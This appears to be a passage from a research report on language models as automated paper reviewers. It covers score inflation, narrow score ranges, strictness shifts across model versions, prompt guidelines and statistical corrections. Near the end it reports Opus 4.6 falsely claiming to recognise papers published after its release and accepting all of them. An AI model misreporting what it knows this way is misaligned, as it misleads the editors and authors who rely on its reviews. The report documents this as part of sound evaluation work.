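MLR's correlation nearly disappears among accepted papers at all three conferences. Restriction of range explains this well at ICLR, because even the text of the human reviews hardly predicted which accepted papers had the higher scores. It doesn't explain the NeurIPS result, where the correlation for human reviews fell only from 0.78 to 0.68. By the formula above, a restriction that caused this fall would have lowered MLR's correlation from 0.45 to about 0.35, but it fell to 0.06. With 52 accepted papers, chance alone would not often produce a gap that large, although the 0.35 is a rough estimate.

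MLR may therefore be better at recognising papers that will be accepted than at judging how good they are. Web search could also have produced this pattern by revealing some of the decisions. But the AI Scientist's reviewer, which doesn't search the web, also had no success with the accepted NeurIPS papers, so leaked decisions can't be the whole explanation.

Both programs did better among rejected papers than among accepted ones, probably because rejected papers vary more in quality, from hopeless submissions to near misses. Either program's scores would be more useful to an editor looking for the weakest submissions than to one choosing among papers already good enough to accept.

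## Score levels: leniency, narrow ranges and changes of model version

An automated reviewer can rank papers reasonably well and still give them the wrong scores. If it scores every paper a point too high, weak papers pass the acceptance threshold. If it gives nearly every paper the same score, authors and editors learn little from it. Both problems are common, and their size can change with each new version of the model.

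### High and flat scores

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* covers more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. To separate the effect of a language model from that of the person using it, the researchers also had GPT-4o write complete reviews of 2025 papers. They avoided GPT-5 because its training data might well have included the real reviews. GPT-4o's overall scores averaged between 6 and 7 for both weak and strong ICLR papers, and its soundness, presentation and contribution scores varied just as little with paper quality.

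The table shows how far GPT-4o's scores were above the human average, for ICLR papers with little sign of AI-written text.

| Score | 480 papers, accepted and rejected | 300 accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness (1–4) | +0.96 | +0.77 |
| Presentation (1–4) | +0.48 | +0.32 |
| Contribution (1–4) | +1.27 | +1.05 |
| Overall (1–10) | +1.62 | +0.71 |

The gaps are smaller for accepted papers because human scores rise with quality more than GPT-4o's do. Human contribution scores at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 averaged about 2.35 for all papers and 2.72 for accepted ones. Adding the gaps to these scores gives rough averages for GPT-4o of 3.6 and 3.8. GPT-4o therefore scored accepted papers about 0.15 points higher than all papers, while human reviewers scored them 0.37 points higher. Part of the human increase is a selection effect, because area chairs tend to accept the papers that reviewers scored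 highly.

Contribution scores were the most inflated and presentation scores the least, as in the tests of DeepSeek-V3.2. The NeurIPS form splits contribution into originality and significance, and GPT-4o overrated each by about 0.8 points.

Reviews that people wrote with AI help were much less lenient than fully automated ones. On papers that had both AI-assisted and unassisted reviews, the AI-assisted reviewers gave overall scores only 0.24 points higher and criterion scores about 0.11 points higher. These reviewers may have corrected the model's scores, or used the model only to write up opinions they already had.

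### A usable order with an unusable threshold

In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate 232 ICLR 2025 submissions from their titles and abstracts. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.42 with human scores, but 97% of them were between 6 and 8. As a result, rejecting every paper the model rated below 6 would have caught only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers scored below 6.

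They also had the model repeatedly choose the better of two papers and turned the results into scores with the Elo system used in chess. The rank correlation was almost the same (0.41), but the same threshold now caught 66.4% of the weak papers.

To test whether the comparisons had improved the ranking or only shifted the scores, they repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions and adjusted each method's threshold until it rejected 59.5% of them, the true share below 6. Cohen's kappa for the direct ratings rose from 0.004 to 0.112, slightly above Elo's 0.079. The direct ratings had therefore already contained some information about how the submissions ranked, but not much, since a single human reviewer reached 0.341.

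Automated reviewers can also be too strict. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 rejected far more papers than it accepted in a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, although it ranked the papers fairly well. Adjusting the acceptance threshold generally helped the models tested, but a more critical prompt didn't reliably improve accuracy.

### Twenty models on the same papers

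The most thorough study of score levels is Guo's audit of ICLR 2027 submissions. Guo had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review the same 24 papers between 8 and 15 November 2026, after the first human reviews but before any decisions. Eight of the papers had low human ratings, eight had middling ratings and eight had high ratings. Some of the models also reviewed larger samples.

Each model received the main text without the authors' names and filled in the official form, with web search turned off. The prompt included a statement that most submissions are not accepted and an instruction not to inflate or deflate scores. Each model then estimated the paper's percentile among all submissions, from 0 (weakest) to 100 (strongest).

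On the four-point scale of the 2027 form, the models gave a 2 (weak rejection) or a 3 (weak acceptance) in 473 of their 475 reviews, while human reviewers did so in 60 of 72. The *accept share* in the next table is the share of papers that a model rated 3 or 4. The last column gives the rank correlation between each model's percentiles and the average human rating.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Accept share | Median percentile | Rank correlation |
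|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 82% | 55 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 46% | 55 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 54% | 62 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 17% | 51 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 12% | 45 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 79% | 75 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September | 33% | 58 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November | 8% | 56.5 | 0.49 |
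| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 17% | 59 | 0.31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | 29% | 65 | 0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September | 4% | 56.5 | 0.24 |
| Human reviews | | 31% | | |

With only 24 papers, the differences between these correlations mean little. But the share of papers that successive Opus models accepted fell from 82% to 12% in under eight months, with no visible change in how well the models ranked papers.

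The percentiles can distinguish between papers that receive the same rating. On 40 ICLR 2026 papers with known outcomes, the ratings from GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra separated accepted papers from the others no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51. Both models gave almost every paper a 2, so most pairs of papers were tied. Their percentiles had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.72.

On the 2027 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's percentiles may match the average of two human reviewers' ratings better than a third reviewer's ratings do. Across 99 papers, the correlation with that average was 0.44 for the percentiles and 0.23 for the third reviewer. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.42, so the advantage is uncertain.

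### From 62% to 10%

Guo preregistered a test of the version change on randomly drawn submissions. On 183 of them, the accept share fell from 62% with Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5. Ninety-five papers moved from acceptance to rejection and none moved the other way. On 60 random papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, again with no paper moving from rejection to acceptance. About 24% of all initial human ratings at ICLR 2027 were a 3 or a 4. Compared with that share, both product lines went from far too lenient to somewhat too strict.

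Random variation can't explain the change. When Guo ran the same versions again on the 24 papers, at most five papers crossed the threshold.

The two Opus versions differed much less in how they ranked papers than in how many they accepted. On 57 other submissions, their percentiles had a correlation of 0.73, while they accepted 58% and 14% of the papers. The version change did reorder some papers, since two runs of the same version had higher correlations, 0.94 and 0.87, on the 24 papers.

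Opus and Gemini both became stricter in newer versions, but in different ways. Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to papers it placed above about the 42nd percentile, while later Opus versions had cut-offs between the 52nd and 58th. The two Gemini models had nearly the same cut-off, but the newer one placed the same papers at lower percentiles.

### Harsher critiques or harsher scoring

A model can become stricter by criticising papers more or by giving a lower score for the same criticism. To separate the two, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from the Opus reviews of the 57 papers. Each Opus version then rated both versions' critiques in a new session, without the paper. The table gives the share of accept ratings.

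| | Scored by Opus 4.6 | Scored by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques by Opus 4.6 | 25% | 44% |
| Critiques by Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

Opus 5.5, the newer model, wrote harsher critiques but scored more leniently. Switching to its critiques lowers the accept share by an average of 31 percentage points (25 with one scorer and 37 with the other). Switching to it as the scorer raises the share by an average of 13 points (19 with one set of critiques and 7 with the other).

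The remaining difference lies between each version's original rating and its rating of its own critique. Opus 4.6 originally accepted 58% of the papers, but only 25% when it saw nothing but its critiques, a drop of 33 points. For Opus 5.5 the drop was only 7 points, from 14% to 7%. The older version had been giving higher scores than its own criticism seemed to justify, and losing that leniency accounts for another 26 points:

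−31 + 13 − 26 = −44 points.

This split depends on whether the scorer also receives the paper. When it did, on the original sample, Opus 5.5 became the harsher scorer by 14 points. The harsher critiques still lowered the accept share by 36 points.

The newer critiques were harsher mainly because they contained more criticism. After GPT-6 Astra rewrote all the critiques in a neutral style, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and those by Opus 4.6 listed 12. GPT-6.1 Sol judged that the papers' text supported 83% of the weaknesses listed by Opus 5.5 and 87% of those listed by Opus 4.6, so most of the extra criticism was not invented. The newer critiques lowered the accept share by 35 points before the rewrite and still lowered it by 24 points afterward.

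Critiques also explained most of the change between the two Gemini models, but hardly any of the smaller change between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol when the scorer couldn't see the paper.

The later Claude models also questioned novelty more often, in 46% to 83% of their reviews, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6. A new version could therefore lower novelty scores more than presentation scores, and a correction fitted to the overall score wouldn't fix the difference.

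### Soundness scores and award papers

GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave a soundness score of 1, the lowest of the three possible scores, in 22% to 24% of their reviews and never gave the highest. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave a 1 in 7% to 8% of theirs, so a 1 is about three times as common from the GPT models.

Most of this difference does not show in the overall ratings. Every paper with the lowest soundness score got a 1 or a 2 overall, but the GPT models also gave a 2 overall in 87% to 90% of their reviews with a middle soundness score.

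Guo also tested 24 papers that won conference awards in 2025 and 2026, leaving out of each model's results the papers it recognised. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 16 of 20 papers a 1 or a 2, and GPT-6 Astra gave 18 of 20 those scores. Claude Opus 5.5 rated 7 of 12 that low, and Gemini 4 Argon 6 of 16.

A different threshold wouldn't solve the problem for the GPT models. GPT-6.1 Sol's median percentile was 56.5 for both award papers and ICLR submissions, and GPT-6 Astra's was 59 for award papers and 58 for submissions. Gemini 4 Argon separated the groups, with medians of 77 and 58. The test may be a little unfair, because leaving out recognised papers probably removed the most famous winners, and award committees can disagree, just as reviewers do.

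### Guidelines in the prompt

The easiest way to correct score levels is to change the instructions. In a July 2026 study of reviewer guidelines, Li and colleagues added official guidelines to the prompts of three open models and compared the models' overall scores with the average human scores for 1,500 ICLR 2024 papers. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) on the ten-point scale. ARR is ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system for several language-processing conferences.

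| Model | No guidelines | ARR | ICLR | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.06 | 3.18 | 2.91 | 2.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 3.86 | 3.27 | 2.91 | 2.72 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.58 | 3.32 | 2.89 | 2.51 |

The NeurIPS guidelines helped most, even though the papers came from ICLR. The benefit depended on the wording as well as the content. When ChatGPT rewrote the same guidelines as a list of instructions, the error for Qwen3-30B-A3B was 3.08, no better than with no guidelines.

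Guessing the human average for every ICLR 2024 paper would give an RMSE of roughly 1.25, and every result in the table is much worse. Without guidelines, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave most papers nearly the same score. Given the error of 3.06, that score must have been far from the human average of about 5, most likely near 8, although Li and colleagues describe this as guessing the average. The guidelines may have helped mainly by lowering the scores. The charts suggest that the scores also followed human ratings more closely with the guidelines, but Li and colleagues report no rank correlation.

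With a checklist that added a point for each good feature of a paper and subtracted one for each bad feature, the errors rose to between 3.9 and 4.6. Errors that large mean most papers ended up near one end of the scale, probably the top.

Qin and colleagues found that an area chair's advice to be selective closed most of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.2's overall scores and the human ones but barely changed how well it ranked papers. The advice also reduced the average gap from 0.56 to 0.19 for soundness, from 0.42 to 0.19 for presentation and from 0.69 to 0.23 for contribution, with little or no change in the rank correlations.

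A prompt that works for one model version can fail for the next. Guo replaced the general warning about inflated scores with an explicit target of giving a 3 or a 4 to about the top 30% of submissions. Opus 5.5 still gave those scores to 12% of submissions, while Opus 4.6 went from 82% to 92%. Each model reviewed one paper at a time, so it couldn't track how many it had already scored that high.

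### Re-centring one criterion

A user who has human scores for some past papers can correct a model's scores directly. The simplest method is *re-centring*, which subtracts the model's average error from every score. Suppose six papers have these contribution scores:

| Paper | Human average | Model | Model, re-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2.0 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
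| D | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 3.0 | 4 | 3 |
| F | 3.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The model's scores are one point too high on average, so re-centring subtracts one point from each. The mean absolute error falls from 1.0 to 0.5, and the mean squared error from 1.33 to 0.33. But B still scores above C and D, although human reviewers preferred both to B, and A is still tied with C and D, so pairwise accuracy stays at 68%.

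Re-centring shifts every score by the same amount, so it cannot correct the order of two papers or break a tie. Here it only reduces the mean absolute error to what guessing 2.5 for every paper would give.

On real papers too, re-centring DeepSeek-V3.2's contribution scores under the neutral prompt would cut their RMSE from 0.85 to 0.45, slightly below the upper limit for a constant guess, without changing the rank correlation.

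Qin and colleagues used a stronger correction for the overall score, which also stretches or squeezes the scores until they vary as much as the human ones. With σ_h and σ_m for the standard deviations of the human and model scores,

corrected score = human mean + (σ_h / σ_m) · (model score − model mean).

The order still doesn't change, because the multiplier is positive. If *r* is the correlation with the human scores, the corrected scores have a mean squared error of

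2σ_h²(1 − *r*).

When a predictor's correlation with human scores, *r*, is below 0.5, spreading its scores as widely as people do gives a larger mean squared error than always guessing the human average. The error of that constant guess is σ_h², the variance of the human scores. To minimise squared error, the predictor's scores should have a standard deviation of only *r*σ_h. A narrow range can therefore be a sensible response to uncertainty, as long as it is centred on the human average and the scores aren't rounded so coarsely that most papers tie.

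One correction for all papers also leaves errors that depend on the type of paper. After Qin and colleagues applied such a correction, all four models they tested still underrated papers on learning theory by 0.36 to 0.62 points. Relative to human reviewers' scores, the models' scores were also 0.7 to 0.9 points higher for the third of papers with the longest titles than for the third with the shortest, after adjustment for other features of the papers. A separate correction for each research area could change how papers from different areas rank against each other, and might improve the ranking.

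Guo tried another correction, in which each version accepts the top 30% of papers by its own percentiles. The two Opus versions then agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when Guo used their ratings. Agreement between the two Gemini models rose from 27 to 50 of 60. But the decisions didn't get measurably closer to those implied by the human ratings.

### Memory of decided papers

Fitting a correction requires papers with known human scores, and the model may have been trained on those papers, their reviews or their decisions. Its scores could then look more accurate than they would on new submissions. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* reports turning off web search to reduce this risk, but that can't remove what the model learned in training.

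Some recent models recognise many papers from their titles. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of 60 decided ICLR 2026 papers and named a first author for 27, all correctly. It recognised 10 of the 15 papers chosen for talks but only 4 of the 15 withdrawn ones, and none of 20 invented titles. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 24 of the 60, while GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra recognised none.

It is less clear that recognising a paper makes the scores more accurate. Konan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 recognised many of their test papers, but its supposed recall of the decisions was no better than chance after correcting for its tendency to answer "accept". It predicted decisions equally well for papers it recognised and papers it didn't. In Guo's audit, Opus 5.5's reviews mentioned recognising 14 decided papers. It accepted 5 of them, exactly as many as expected from its ratings of similar papers.

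A model can also be wrong when it claims to recognise a paper. Opus 4.6 claimed to recognise 11 of the decided papers and accepted all of them, although ICLR had rejected three and the authors had withdrawn one. About five acceptances would have been normal. It also claimed to recognise 19 of the 2027 submissions, all of which first appeared online at least three months after its release. These claims probably reflect a favourable assessment of the paper rather than memory, so excluding every paper a model claims to recognise could remove the ones it rates highest.

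Memorized decisions can also distort comparisons between versions. A newer model has usually been trained on more recent data. If that data includes the decisions on last year's papers, the model may predict them better without being a better reviewer. Papers still under review avoid this problem because they have no decisions yet. The fall in Opus's accept share from 62% to 10% was measured on such papers.
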